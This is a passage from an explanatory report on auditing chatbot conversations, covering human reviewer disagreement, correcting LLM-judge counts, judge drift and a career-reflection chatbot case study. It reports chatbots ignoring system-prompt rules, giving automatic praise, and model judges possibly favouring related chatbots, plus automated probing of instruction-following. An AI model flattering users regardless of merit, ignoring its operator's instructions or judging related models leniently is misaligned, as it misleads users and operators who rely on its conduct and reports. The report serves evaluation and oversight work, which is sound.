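This happened because raters relied too heavily on the assistant. When its verdict was right, showing it with the reasoning and evidence raised accuracy from about 71% to 86%. When it was wrong, raters shown the same information were significantly less accurate than when they worked alone, despite an on-screen warning that the assistant could be mistaken. Showing only quotations raised accuracy less when the assistant was right, to 79.3%, but did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

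As raters gained practice, the quotations stopped helping, and a display that included the assistant's verdict and confidence reduced their accuracy. Marlow's operator should therefore test an assistant on its own reviewers, and repeat the test once they have some experience. A cautious design would show the relevant tariff page and account record but no verdict. If the operator wants a verdict, the reviewer can record a score before seeing it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of step reduced over-reliance, though the assistant then saves less time.

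### Noise or a difference of values

Reviewers can also disagree when neither has made a mistake. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists had assessed more than 1,800 model replies involving serious mental health situations. Pairs of experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which OpenAI described as fair reliability.

We can't calculate kappa from this because OpenAI didn't say how often the clinicians rejected a reply. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if each clinician had rejected half of the replies, and between 0.09 and 0.28 if each had rejected a fifth. The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. That comparison could still hold despite considerable disagreement if the disagreement affected both models equally, but the share of replies that count as bad would still depend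 on the clinician.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, looked for the cause of disagreement among expert raters. Three psychiatrists used the same scoring guide to rate 360 replies to invented mental health prompts on eight factors. Reliability was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when differences in scores reflect differences between the replies and near 0 when they mostly reflect the raters or chance. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below a common minimum of 0.40.

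The three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed mostly on principle, and that averaging their scores would hide this. Three people are too few to show how common each view is among psychiatrists, but the consistent gaps are hard to explain as carelessness.

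A larger panel produces a steadier average. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling, the reliability of one expert's scores was only 0.20 to 0.26 on most scales, while the estimates for panel averages were 0.79 to 0.84. The study presents the panel figures as descriptive because different experts rated different transcripts. Experts may still apply different standards even when their average is steady. If six clinicians want more caution and three want more warmth, their average may correspond to a reply that none of them would choose.

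An auditor can partly separate noise from differences in values by having reviewers score some conversations again a few weeks later. Reviewers who contradict their earlier scores are probably guessing or tired. If reviewers repeat their earlier scores but disagree with each other, they are probably applying different standards.

Reviewers can disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers in the same audit. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) had a large group of raters judge whether conversations were safe, and some raters changed their answers when shown the same conversation again. About a quarter of the conversations also split the group almost evenly. A panel of three to five raters per conversation, a common size at the time, could easily have failed to reveal these splits.

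How a report should show disagreement between reviewers depends on the criterion. If they disagree about the amount of Marlow's standing charge, a third person can look it up, and the report needs only the settled score. Whether a reply is courteous to a customer who can't pay their bills is a matter of values, so the report should show where the reviewers differed. Suppose one reviewer fails 8 of 100 such replies and another fails 14, with 6 failed by both. The report can state that both reviewers failed 6% and at least one failed 16%, and describe what each was looking for. An average of 11% would wrongly suggest that they applied a single standard. The operator can then choose the standard and add it to the codebook for the next audit.

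### Fatigue, order and time

The best evidence here on fatigue comes from the tweets mentioned earlier. Abdulmumin and colleagues had three native speakers of Setswana label the sentiment of tweets in seven batches of 500. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that, like the prevalence-adjusted one, assumes every label is equally common. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The overall figure was 0.76, which is excellent on the scale they used but does not show the decline.

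As the work went on, two of the three annotators more often gave long runs of the same label, which may mean that they were paying less attention. They also worked faster, but speed had no clear connection with agreement. Agreement varied much more with the time between the annotators' labels. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart.

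The gaps may not have caused the disagreement. The later batches had longer gaps and partly coincided with university tests and deadlines, so tiredness could explain much of the pattern. People who label the same tweet within a minute may also be sitting side by side. The study measured agreement, not accuracy, which may have fallen by more or less. Even so, Marlow's auditor should schedule reviewers to work in the same weeks and calculate agreement weekly instead of once at the end.

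A long run of identical answers is weak evidence that a reviewer is not paying attention, because a reviewer looking for a rare fault can expect to pass dozens of conversations in a row. Auditors can test attention better by planting conversations with known faults, provided they exclude these from the violation rate.

There is less evidence on order effects. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) suggests that boredom and fatigue lowered quality in the second half of a task but does not test this. A fairly rude reply may also seem acceptable after several worse ones. Giving each reviewer a different random order takes almost no effort and prevents the same conversations from always coming last, though it doesn't reduce fatigue.

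Checking facts properly takes far longer than reading. The raters in the first DeepMind test checked about 25 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. In later tests, most of them with an assistant on the screen, the rate was 13 to 15 an hour, or more than four minutes each. But crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) averaged 35 minutes for 20 items in a labelling task that required no research. At four minutes per claim, checking 300 of Marlow's claims would take 20 hours. Reviewers with the account records open may be quicker, unless they have to search several systems.

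### What the remedies cost

Suppose Marlow has four reviewers, who each need six minutes to score a conversation on everything except factual claims. The basic audit takes 40 hours of reviewer time for 400 conversations and another 20 for 300 claims. These invented figures can be used to estimate roughly how much reviewer time each remedy would take.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Extra hours |
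|---|---|---|
| All four reviewers score two batches of 20 and discuss each for an hour | Different readings of the codebook | 24 |
| A second reviewer scores 100 conversations | Measuring disagreement | 10 |
| A third person settles 30 disagreements, at 10 minutes each | Wrong or unclear verdicts | 5 |
| Each reviewer scores 5 earlier conversations again | Telling noise from different standards | 2 |
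| Each reviewer scores 10 planted conversations | Inattention and shared mistakes | 4, plus preparation |
| A second person checks all 300 claims | Missed factual errors | 20 |

Together these measures add 65 hours and more than double the work of the audit. The repeated and planted conversations take little time and are worth including in almost any audit. Training takes the most time, but later audits also benefit from it if the same people return. A second check of every claim is harder to justify. The auditor could recheck 60 claims in four hours and continue only if that turns up many errors.

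Researchers disagree about whether to spend extra reviewer hours on more ratings of the same items or on more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each rater's habits across items, which in one data set raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100.

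The results may differ because people disagree much more on some tasks than on others. All three papers also mainly compare systems, while Marlow's auditor wants to estimate a rate. Careful reviewers should agree on whether a name or a charge is wrong, so their hours are better spent on more conversations. The operator may learn more about courtesy towards customers in debt from ten people reading the same 40 replies than from one person reading 400.

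## Model judges and how to correct their counts

Reading 400 conversations with Marlow, the invented assistant, put its rate of scope failures between 1.7% and 5.2%. Halving that range would take about 1,200 more conversations, or 120 hours of reading at six minutes each. A model judge could instead score all 40,000 of Marlow's monthly conversations. The audit of the career-reflection chatbot used model judges on 17,930 turns.

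Model judges make mistakes, and when a fault is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false positives than there are real cases. The auditor needs human labels to find out how often the judge is wrong, and must then correct the judge's count.

### Testing the judge

The judge works from the same codebook as the reviewers, with the same examples and decision rules, and it needs the same account records.

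The auditor drafts the judge's prompt on pilot conversations, then freezes the prompt, model version and settings before testing the judge against the held-out reference labels. These are agreed human scores for conversations that nobody used while writing the prompt. An auditor who tries five prompts on those conversations and keeps the best one will probably overrate it, because it came out best partly by luck. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, warn that choosing a judge this way makes it easier for a bad chatbot to pass. They also compared judge prompts on a set of toxic comments and found that a combination of prompts made fewer errors of both kinds than either of two single prompts. A judge therefore needs a new test after any change to the wording of its prompt.

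Each criterion also needs its own test, because a kappa averaged over all the criteria can hide low agreement on some of them. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) had Grok 4.3 code 41,450 chatbot replies from simulated conversations about suicidal thoughts. A member of the team coded 100 of them without seeing the model's codes. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was 0.88 for whether a reply advised moving the means of self-harm out of reach, but 0.28 for whether it accepted the user's wish to talk only to the chatbot. The researchers analysed only criteria with a kappa above 0.60.

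An auditor can use kappa to decide whether to drop a criterion, but not to correct a count. The correction requires the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of sound conversations it flags by mistake.

### Correcting the count

Suppose the judge for Marlow's scope criterion has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.04, and the true violation rate is 3.0%.

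| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 960 | 240 | 1,200 |
| Sound conversation | 1,552 | 37,248 | 38,800 |
| Total | 2,512 | 37,488 | 40,000 |

The judge is right about 95.5% of the conversations, but it flags 6.28% of them, more than twice the true rate, and only 38% of its flags are right. The large sample doesn't correct this error. For 2,512 flags in 40,000 conversations, the usual 95% interval runs from 6.0% to 6.5%, which is narrow but excludes the true rate.

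If the auditor knows both error rates, the correction is simple:

> true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For Marlow this gives (0.0628 − 0.04) ÷ (0.80 − 0.04) = 0.0228 ÷ 0.76, or 3.0%. The numerator removes the flags the judge would raise even if Marlow never failed, and the denominator allows for the failures the judge misses. The formula works only if the judge flags a larger share of real failures than of sound conversations.

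*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, for any report of a judge's counts. The paper shows that uncorrected counts overstate low true rates and understate high ones. For Marlow's judge, false alarms and missed violations cancel out at a true rate of about 17%. Most violation rates in an audit are far below that, so the raw count will usually be too high.

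The raw count also understates changes. If Marlow's true rate doubled to 6.0%, the flagged rate would rise by only about a third, from 6.28% to 8.56%.

### Twelve failures are too few

In practice, the auditor has to estimate the two error rates from human labels. A random sample of 400 conversations contains about 12 failures. Suppose the judge catches 10 of them and wrongly flags 16 of the 388 sound conversations. Its estimated sensitivity is 83%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 55% to 95%. Even if the false positive rate were exactly 4%, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 4.5% because of the uncertainty in sensitivity.

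Uncertainty in the false positive rate affects the corrected rate more than uncertainty in the sensitivity does, even though the false positive rate comes from 388 conversations and its interval runs only from 2.6% to 6.6%. With a sensitivity of 0.80, a false positive rate of 2.6% would give a corrected rate of 4.8%, while 6.6% would give a negative one, which the auditor would have to report as zero. Sound conversations far outnumber failures, so a small error in how often the judge flags sound ones can greatly change the result.

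Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that combines the uncertainty in the flagged rate with the uncertainty in both error rates. For these counts, the corrected rate is 2.7%, with an interval from 0% to 5.5%. That interval is wider than the one from the 400 human labels alone (1.7% to 5.2%), even though it uses 40,000 machine verdicts.

Scoring more conversations would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. If the auditor knew both error rates exactly, the interval would shrink to about 2.7% to 3.3%.

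### Extra labels among flagged and unflagged conversations

An auditor can find more failures with less reading by having reviewers read conversations that the judge flagged, since 38% of those are real failures, compared with 3% of the whole log. Adding these failures to the first sample would inflate the estimate of the judge's sensitivity, because reviewers who read only flagged conversations can't find failures the judge missed. For example, if reviewers read 100 flagged conversations and confirm 38 failures, the combined count would be 48 caught out of 50, a sensitivity of 96%.

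Reviewers need to read unflagged conversations too, and the auditor has to weight each group by its size, as in any stratified sample. Suppose the reviewers also read 300 unflagged conversations and find 2 failures.

| Group | Conversations in the log | Read | Failures found | Estimated failures in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,512 | 100 | 38 | 955 |
| Unflagged | 37,488 | 300 | 2 | 250 |
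| Total | 40,000 | 400 | 40 | 1,205 |

The estimated rate is 3.0%, and the estimated sensitivity is 79% (955 of 1,205). The margin of error for the rate is about 1.0 percentage points, compared with about 1.7 for 400 random conversations. The 1.0 figure is rough because it depends on the two missed failures found. For the unflagged group alone, the interval runs from about 70 to about 900 missed failures.

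The auditor should shuffle the two groups together so that reviewers don't know which group a conversation came from. It also makes sense to keep the random 400 and add these labels to them, because the random sample can be used for every criterion, while conversations the judge flagged for scope don't help measure courtesy. For the extra conversations, reviewers can answer only the question the operator most needs settled.

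Lee and colleagues suggest a related way to divide the labelling when the auditor can influence the number of failures in the labelled set, for example by including failures from earlier audits. They start with a pilot of about ten failures and ten sound outputs, estimate how often the judge errs on each kind, and then collect more of the kind that adds most to the uncertainty. For a rare fault like Marlow's, this will often mean collecting more sound conversations.

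### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula uses the human labels only to measure the judge's accuracy. It leaves out the most direct evidence in those labels, which is that reviewers found 12 failures in 400 conversations.

Prediction-powered inference uses the judge to adjust that human count. The judge scores the same 400 conversations and the rest of the log. If it flags a larger share of the 400 than of the whole log, the sample probably contains slightly more failures than average, so the estimate should come down a little. The judge may flag far too many conversations without distorting the estimate, because the same bias affects both rates and the method uses only the difference between them.

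Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, describe a version called PPI++:

> estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate in the log − judge's rate in the human sample)

The weight λ depends mainly on how closely the judge's flags match the human verdicts. If the flags are no better than chance, λ is near zero and the estimate is close to the human rate. In Marlow's sample, the judge flagged 26 of 400 conversations, or 6.5%, and λ is 0.38. The estimate is 3.0% + 0.38 × (6.28% − 6.5%), or 2.9%.

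The adjustment is small, but it also makes the estimate more precise. The last column below gives the number of randomly chosen outputs that humans would need to label to get about the same precision without a judge, if the judge's true error rates match those assumed at the start.

| Method | Human labels | Estimate for Marlow | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human count alone | 400 random | 3.0% | 400 labels |
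| Correction formula | The same 400 | 2.7% | 160 labels |
| PPI++ | The same 400 | 2.9% | 560 labels |
| Flagged and unflagged groups | 100 flagged, 300 unflagged | 3.0% | 1,000 labels |

With PPI++, the judge's 40,000 verdicts are therefore only as useful as about 160 extra human labels. An operator gains more by using the judge to choose which conversations people should read.

PPI++ needs human labels from the same population as the log, but Lee and colleagues show that the correction formula remains unbiased under changes between the labelled set and the new data that bias other methods. For example, an auditor can still use the formula with a labelled batch in which failures were unusually common, provided that the judge catches the same share of failures and wrongly flags the same share of sound conversations in the batch and in the log.

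### Two methods from 2026

Shen and colleagues propose a constrained maximum-likelihood estimator. It jointly estimates the violation rate, the judge's sensitivity and its false positive rate by finding the values that make all the observed human and judge labels most probable. The sensitivity and false positive rate must stay within ranges calculated from the human labels. This prevents a small sample from producing an absurd sensitivity, but introduces some bias if a true value lies outside its range.

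The method assumes that the outputs in the labelled set and the larger set are independent draws from the same chatbot, that every criterion has a yes/no answer, and that the judge is equally reliable on all outputs. A second version drops the last assumption by grouping outputs by the judge's confidence. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the first version's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of rival methods, including PPI++. The grouped version's error was up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest rival. The gains were largest when human labels were few.

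These results may not carry over to rare faults. Shen and colleagues ran simulations with a true failure rate of 1% and a nearly perfect judge, with a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. The average estimate was about 2%, whether people had labelled 25, 50 or 100 outputs. With 100 labels, the typical error was 7.7 percentage points (the square root of the reported mean squared error). Simply counting the failures among those 100 labels would have had a typical error of 1.0 point. A few extreme estimates probably cause most of the difference, because more than a third of such samples contain no failures and so give no information about sensitivity. I would not use this estimator on Marlow's rarer faults without a labelled set that contains a fair number of them.

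Feng and colleagues answer a narrower question, which is whether the failure rate is below a limit. Their test converts the limit into the flagged rate that a chatbot exactly at the limit would produce:

> flagged rate at the limit = false positive rate + (sensitivity − false positive rate) × limit

If Marlow's operator set a limit of 5%, this would be 0.04 + 0.76 × 0.05, or 7.8%. The test then subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in the flagged rate and in both error rates. With 12 labelled failures and 388 labelled sound conversations, the margin is about 1.8 points, so the judge would have to flag less than about 6.0% of conversations for Marlow to pass. It flags 6.28%, so the test can't confirm that Marlow is within the limit, even though its true rate of 3.0% is well below it.

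The test assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the human-labelled and judge-labelled sets. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, the test kept the chance of wrongly passing a chatbot at about the intended 5%. Feng and colleagues also derive the condition under which it beats a test on the human labels alone. With a true rate of 3.0%, a limit of 5% and a sensitivity of 0.80, their formula requires the judge's false positive rate to be about 0.5% or lower, not 4%. Prediction-powered methods usually detected good chatbots more often than this test, but this one shows directly which judge error is causing the problem, which helps an operator choose a better judge. Feng and colleagues caution that the test's approximations may be less accurate when failures are rare.

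Both methods, like the simple correction, assume the human labels are correct. If Marlow's reviewers missed half of the scope failures, even a perfect correction would reproduce the reviewers' rate rather than the true one.

### Four judges on the same 200 replies

The October 2026 study of conversations about suicide gives an idea of how much the choice of judge matters. Grok 4.3 coded all the replies, then three other models coded 200 of them with the same prompt.

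| Share of replies coded as | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising the user to move means of self-harm out of reach | 24.0% | 24.5% | 20.7% | 22.1% |
| Recommending outside help | 58.0% | 58.5% | 51.8% | 44.3% |
| Acknowledging the chatbot's limitations | 12.5% | 14.0% | 9.1% | 3.8% |
| Presenting the chatbot as the user's support | 35.0% | 28.0% | 23.2% | 14.5% |

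The judges gave similar rates for advice about the means of self-harm, which a reader can identify in the text. They differed far more on whether the chatbot presented itself as the user's support, although that criterion had passed the human check with a kappa of 0.68. Grok 4.3 also gave the same answer on three repeated passes for 89.3% of replies. A judge can therefore be consistent and agree reasonably well with a person, yet give a rate more than twice another judge's.

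Some of the gap may come from missing verdicts rather than differences in judgement. Claude Opus 5 returned unreadable output for 69 of the 200 replies and Gemini 3.7 Flash for 36, and Nepal and colleagues excluded those replies for the judge concerned. Claude's 14.5% is therefore 19 of 131 replies, and its rate over all 200 could be anywhere from 9.5% to 44%, depending on the missing verdicts. The missing replies were probably not typical, because Claude's rate for recommending outside help is also about 14 points below Grok 4.3's, although such recommendations are easy to spot. Mistral Small checked each reply for them during the conversations, and Grok 4.3 agreed with it on 98.6% of more than 41,000 replies.

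The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of Grok, which both coded all 200 replies with identical instructions. Grok 4.3 found 70 replies that presented the chatbot as the user's support, and Grok 4.7 found 56, a fifth fewer.

An auditor of Marlow should count unreadable verdicts, rerun them, and report how many remain. Two model judges can't replace human labels. If one flags 6% of conversations and the other 3%, there is no particular reason to think their average is right.

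### Related models

A judge may be lenient toward a chatbot built on the same model, or on another model from the same company, because the two make the same mistakes or because the judge prefers a familiar style. Nepal and colleagues ran a small check for this on the 117 replies that all four judges had coded. Claude Opus 5 matched the other judges' consensus on 98.5% of codes for replies from its own company's chatbots and 98.9% for replies from other companies' chatbots. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the figures were 96.0% and 97.9%.

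These differences are slight, and they don't establish favouritism, since a judge could also depart from the consensus by being harsher on chatbots from its own company. The researchers couldn't make the same check for Grok 4.3, their main judge, because the sample contained no replies from its company's chatbots. Mistral Small came from a company with no chatbot in the study, which is an easy precaution to take.

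Favouritism does the most harm when an operator uses one judge to compare two chatbots. Suppose both have a true violation rate of 3.0%, but the judge catches 80% of failures by one and only 60% by the other, which is related to the judge. If the auditor uses the 80% figure to correct both counts, the related chatbot's corrected rate comes out at 2.2%, and the operator may switch to it even though its true rate is no lower. The auditor can prevent this by estimating the judge's error rates separately for each chatbot, with human labels from both.

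### When the judge changes between audits

An operator who repeats the audit may be using a different judge, even if nobody decided to replace it. Some model names are aliases that point to whatever version the company currently serves. The October study tested one such alias, for the default ChatGPT model. Another model in the study, Qwen 3.8 Max, became unavailable on the service that supplied it after the researchers collected their data.

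A small change in the judge's error rate can look like a large change in the chatbot. If the judge's false positive rate rises from 4% to 5% while Marlow's true rate stays at 3.0%, the judge will flag 7.25% of conversations. An auditor who still uses the old error rates will report a corrected rate of 4.3%, and the operator will start looking for a fault in Marlow that doesn't exist.

The auditor should request a fixed version of the judge model where one is available, and save the version name returned with each verdict. Before every audit, the judge should also rescore a stored set of labelled conversations. Different verdicts on the same text show that the judge has changed. If the judge has to be replaced, the new one can rescore the previous audit's conversations so that the operator can compare both audits using the same judge.

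A stored set can't detect every problem, because the judge may make more mistakes on this month's conversations if, for example, Marlow has a new system prompt or customers are asking about a new tariff. Each audit therefore also needs human labels for some conversations from its own log.

### Offscript and automated probing

Offscript, the December 2025 tool whose disputed flags helped show the need for a pilot, uses a model both to play the user and to judge the replies. Clark and colleagues tested 65 instructions from a collection of 115, leaving out those unrelated to seeking information, such as requests to talk like Donald Trump.

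The auditing model, GPT-5 Mini, could take up to 20 actions per instruction. With each action, it could open a conversation with the target chatbot, send a further message, or flag a conversation for human review. It could choose each message based on what had happened so far. It opened an average of 2.26 conversations per instruction and flagged at least one conversation for 84.6% of the 65 instructions.

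Both reviewers confirmed a violation in only 22.2% of the flagged conversations, and the kappa between them was 0.38. Some confirmed cases were informative. In one, the user had asked for short answers to questions in parentheses and full answers to all others, but GPT-5 Chat sometimes gave full answers to both. An operator whose chatbot has a similar rule would want to know that before launch.

As with red-teaming, none of these percentages estimates how often the chatbot breaks its instructions in ordinary use. With 40 actions instead of 20, the auditing model would probably have flagged more instructions for the same chatbot. The correction formula can't fix this because it removes a judge's errors from a count of real conversations, and these conversations were generated by the auditing model. People also reviewed only the flagged conversations, so nobody knows how many violations the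 auditing model caused but didn't flag.

Marlow's operator could still run such a tool on each new system prompt. If it found that Marlow promises refunds to customers who mention a solicitor, the auditor could add that case to the codebook and search the log for customers who had mentioned one.

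## A complete audit: the career reflection agent

Marlow's auditor can read only a small part of the log. Nepal and colleagues had a log small enough for model judges to label all 17,930 turns that a career-reflection chatbot and its users exchanged in two studies in 2025. Their rates have no sampling error, but they still include the judges' mistakes. Since the rates for the whole log are known, readers can calculate what a random sample from it would probably have shown.

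### The trial and its two prompts

The conversations come from a randomised trial in which some of the same researchers asked young adults to reflect on their careers over four days. Participants chose a goal, then an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it, then three concrete steps, and finally imagined their future selves. The researchers randomly assigned each person to either a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o or an online form with nearly the same questions.

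The trial ran first with students in May and June, then with a larger national sample in October and November. In the second study, chatbot users ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful than people who used the form. The differences were small (standardised coefficients of 0.04 to 0.08, where 0 means no difference). But earlier studies had mostly reported that users found such conversations engaging and thought more deeply, and a form costs almost nothing to run. Nepal and colleagues wanted to know whether something the chatbot did, such as flattering people or ignoring its instructions, could explain the result.

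In all, 185 participants had 687 sessions with the chatbot. The students had found it repetitive, so the team rewrote the system prompt between the studies. The first prompt made the chatbot a "career reflection facilitator" with strict rules, such as asking one question at a time. The second made it a "conversation partner" and relied more on rules about manner. The same model did the same job under two sets of instructions, which few auditors get to see. If only one prompt contains an instruction and the behaviour is the same under both, the instruction probably had no effect.

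### Coding every turn

Nine codes describe what a chatbot turn does: ask an open question, ask a closed question, restate what the participant said, praise (which includes approval and reassurance), challenge, advise, manage the task, demand a decision, or "stack" questions by asking for two or more answers at once. Most turns do several of these. Each participant turn received one category, such as exploring or committing, a certainty rating, and a mark if it contained an insight about the participant's own life.

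After the pilot, two coders labelled 100 chatbot turns and 100 participant turns. Kappa was at least 0.65 for ten of the twelve fields, but 0.54 for insight and only 0.34 for challenge.

The figure for challenge is low partly because challenges were rare, and the prevalence-adjusted kappa was 0.86. Together, the two figures imply that the coders disagreed on 7 of the 100 turns and both saw a challenge in only about two. When one coder flagged a challenge, the other agreed only about a third of the time.

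Nepal and colleagues then tested four models as judges on the turns where both coders had agreed. They had fixed the selection rule before seeing any scores. For each field, the judge's kappa against the agreed labels had to come within 0.05 of the kappa between the two coders, and one mid-priced model would code every field it qualified for. GPT-5.6 Luna Pro qualified for ten fields. Claude Sonnet 5 coded challenge, where it scored 0.85, and insight, where it scored 0.50, just enough to qualify.

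Fixing the rule in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever judge gives the most interesting result. But this rule sets a low bar where people disagree. A kappa of 0.29 would have been enough for challenge. Grok 4.5 therefore also qualified, with 0.39, although it matched the coders far less well than Claude did. An appendix to the study gives a stricter version of the rule, in which a judge had to match or exceed the human figure. Claude would have failed that version on insight.

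Claude's 0.85 on challenge also calls for some caution, because the coders agreed on so few challenges that the figure must rest on a handful of them. The test also left out every turn the coders disagreed on, and those were probably the hardest.

### What the chatbot did

| Behaviour | First prompt | Result | Second prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length | Avoid long responses | 24% of replies within two sentences | One or two sentences | 72% of replies within two sentences |
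| Stacked questions | Ask one question at a time | 39% of turns | No such rule | 42% of turns |
| Participant responses | At least 15 per session | 7% of sessions reached 15 | No minimum | Average of 14.2 |
| Scripted ending | Required | 97% of sessions | Required | 98% of sessions |
| Advice | Offer suggestions | 20% of turns | Not mentioned | 8% of turns |
| Restating or summarising | Connect key insights | 89% of turns | Summarise occasionally | 84% of turns |
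| Praise | Only when necessary or appropriate | 84% of turns | Do not praise automatically | 52% of turns |
| Challenge | Not mentioned | 1.1% of turns | Ask gently challenging questions | 1.2% of turns |

The two-sentence limit worked fairly well, and 92% of replies under the second prompt had no more than three sentences. The share of replies that kept to the limit fell from 82% early in sessions to 62% after the fifteenth turn. Conversation length may not be the only reason. In the planning activity, which called for three steps with four details each from participants, the chatbot often put several questions and a demand for a commitment into one turn. The later figure also comes only from the longer sessions.

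Praise appeared in 51.7% of turns under the second prompt, despite the instruction against automatic praise. Excluding brief openers such as "Great" would probably lower the figure to about a third. The prompt allows some praise and sets no limit, so neither figure is a violation rate.

To test whether the praise was automatic, Nepal and colleagues calculated how often the chatbot gave it after each kind of message. The rate stayed between 48% and 57% whether the participant was exploring options, describing a bad day or typing only a few words, and rose to 67% after a commitment. The praise seems automatic, since its rate was similar for almost every kind of message.

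The second prompt asked for challenges and the first did not, yet the rate of challenges was about 1% under both. This is the study's best evidence that an instruction had no effect. However, the codebook counts only doubts that the participant hadn't raised, while "gently challenging" in the prompt may also cover probing questions about a worry the participant brought up. A broader definition would give a higher rate and might show a difference between the prompts.

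In the second study, 55% of participants never received a challenge. Nepal and colleagues therefore describe the few challenges as unevenly spread, but chance alone would have produced much the same result. Each participant received about 57 chatbot turns, and if every turn had a 1.2% chance of being a challenge, about half the participants would have received none.

Some countable rules also failed. The chatbot stacked questions in 39% of turns when the prompt forbade it and in 42% when it didn't. Only 7% of sessions reached the required 15 responses. This shortfall wasn't entirely due to the chatbot, since participants could stop when they liked. Still, sessions averaged 14.2 responses under the second prompt, which set no minimum, compared with 9.2 under the first.

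The study's title, *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, is therefore truer of the length limit and the scripted endings than of the countable rules as a whole. In the discussion, Nepal and colleagues also claim that no manner rule changed the chatbot's behaviour, which is too strong. Praise fell from 84% to 52% after the instruction became firmer. The new wording may have helped, as they acknowledge elsewhere, though the participants had changed too.

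### What 100 turns would have shown

Suppose an auditor had drawn 100 chatbot turns at random from the 6,935 in the second study and labelled them exactly as the judges did.

| Behaviour | Rate in the full log | Likely count in 100 turns | 95% Wilson interval from that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply within two sentences | 72% | 72 | 62.5% to 79.9% |
| Praise | 51.7% | 52 | 42.3% to 61.5% |
| Challenge | 1.2% | 1 | 0.2% to 5.4% |

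The praise would have been obvious. The auditor would have had a 30% chance of finding no challenges, a 36% chance of finding one and a 34% chance of finding more. With any of these results, the auditor could probably have told the operator that the instruction wasn't working. Even after finding none, the auditor could have put the rate of challenges at no more than about 3%.

The same sample would be far too small to reliably measure an improvement. If a new prompt tripled the challenge rate to 3.6%, the auditor would need about 630 turns from each prompt for an 80% chance of distinguishing the increase from random variation.

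The auditor might also have labelled the turns differently from the judges. Of the coders' own 100 chatbot turns, both coders saw a challenge in about two, and at least one did in about nine. A lone reviewer could therefore have reported a rate anywhere from about 2% to 9%. For a behaviour this rare and hard to define, the choice of reviewer may affect the reported rate more than which turns happen to be sampled.

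The choice of which 100 turns to read also affects the measured rate. The chatbot praised one participant in 24% of its turns and another in 73%. An auditor who got 100 turns by reading everything the chatbot wrote to two people could have badly misjudged the overall rate of praise.

Scattered turns, by contrast, can't show what happened to any one person. In this sample, the auditor would have seen less than one turn per participant on average. The study's main finding about outcomes required counting everything the chatbot had demanded of each person over four days and matching that count to the person's surveys.

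### Demands to decide and career doubt

Each participant in the second study received about ten of the scripted demands for a decision. Participants answered 1,145 of these demands, and 175 of their answers weren't decisions. For example, a participant asked to choose between seeking advice and applying for many jobs might say they wanted to do both. The chatbot almost always asked again after such an answer, and one participant complained afterwards that it sometimes just rephrased its questions.

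Just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment. Commitments after a second demand were less certain than demanded decisions in general, averaging 3.82 compared with 4.31 on the five-point certainty scale.

Nepal and colleagues tested whether eight features of a person's conversations predicted four outcomes at the end of the programme, 32 tests in all. One association remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Participants who had received more demands to decide reported more career doubt, after adjustment for their initial doubt, age and gender (standardised beta 0.25, 95% interval 0.14 to 0.36). Someone who received one standard deviation more demands than average would be expected to score a quarter of a standard deviation higher on doubt.

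Praise showed no link to any outcome. Participants who received more praise were more doubtful, but they had been more doubtful before the programme began, and the link disappeared once the analysis took that into account. Every participant received a good deal of praise, so the study can't show what would happen without any.

Checking whether a chatbot follows its prompt therefore doesn't show whether it helps the user. An audit that only compared the transcripts with the prompt would have criticised the excessive praise, which went against the instructions but did no measurable harm. It would have passed the demands to decide, which followed the script but were associated with a worse outcome. Participants sounded slightly more certain at the end of a session than at the start, so their own words gave little warning of that outcome.

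With 32 tests, one or two would normally look significant by chance, but this result had a p-value below 0.001 after correction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The participants' own indecision is harder to rule out. The trial randomly assigned people to the chatbot or the form, but not to more or fewer demands. The chatbot asked again when people hesitated, and hesitant people may well have ended up doubtful anyway. Adjusting for their initial doubt removes only part of this problem.

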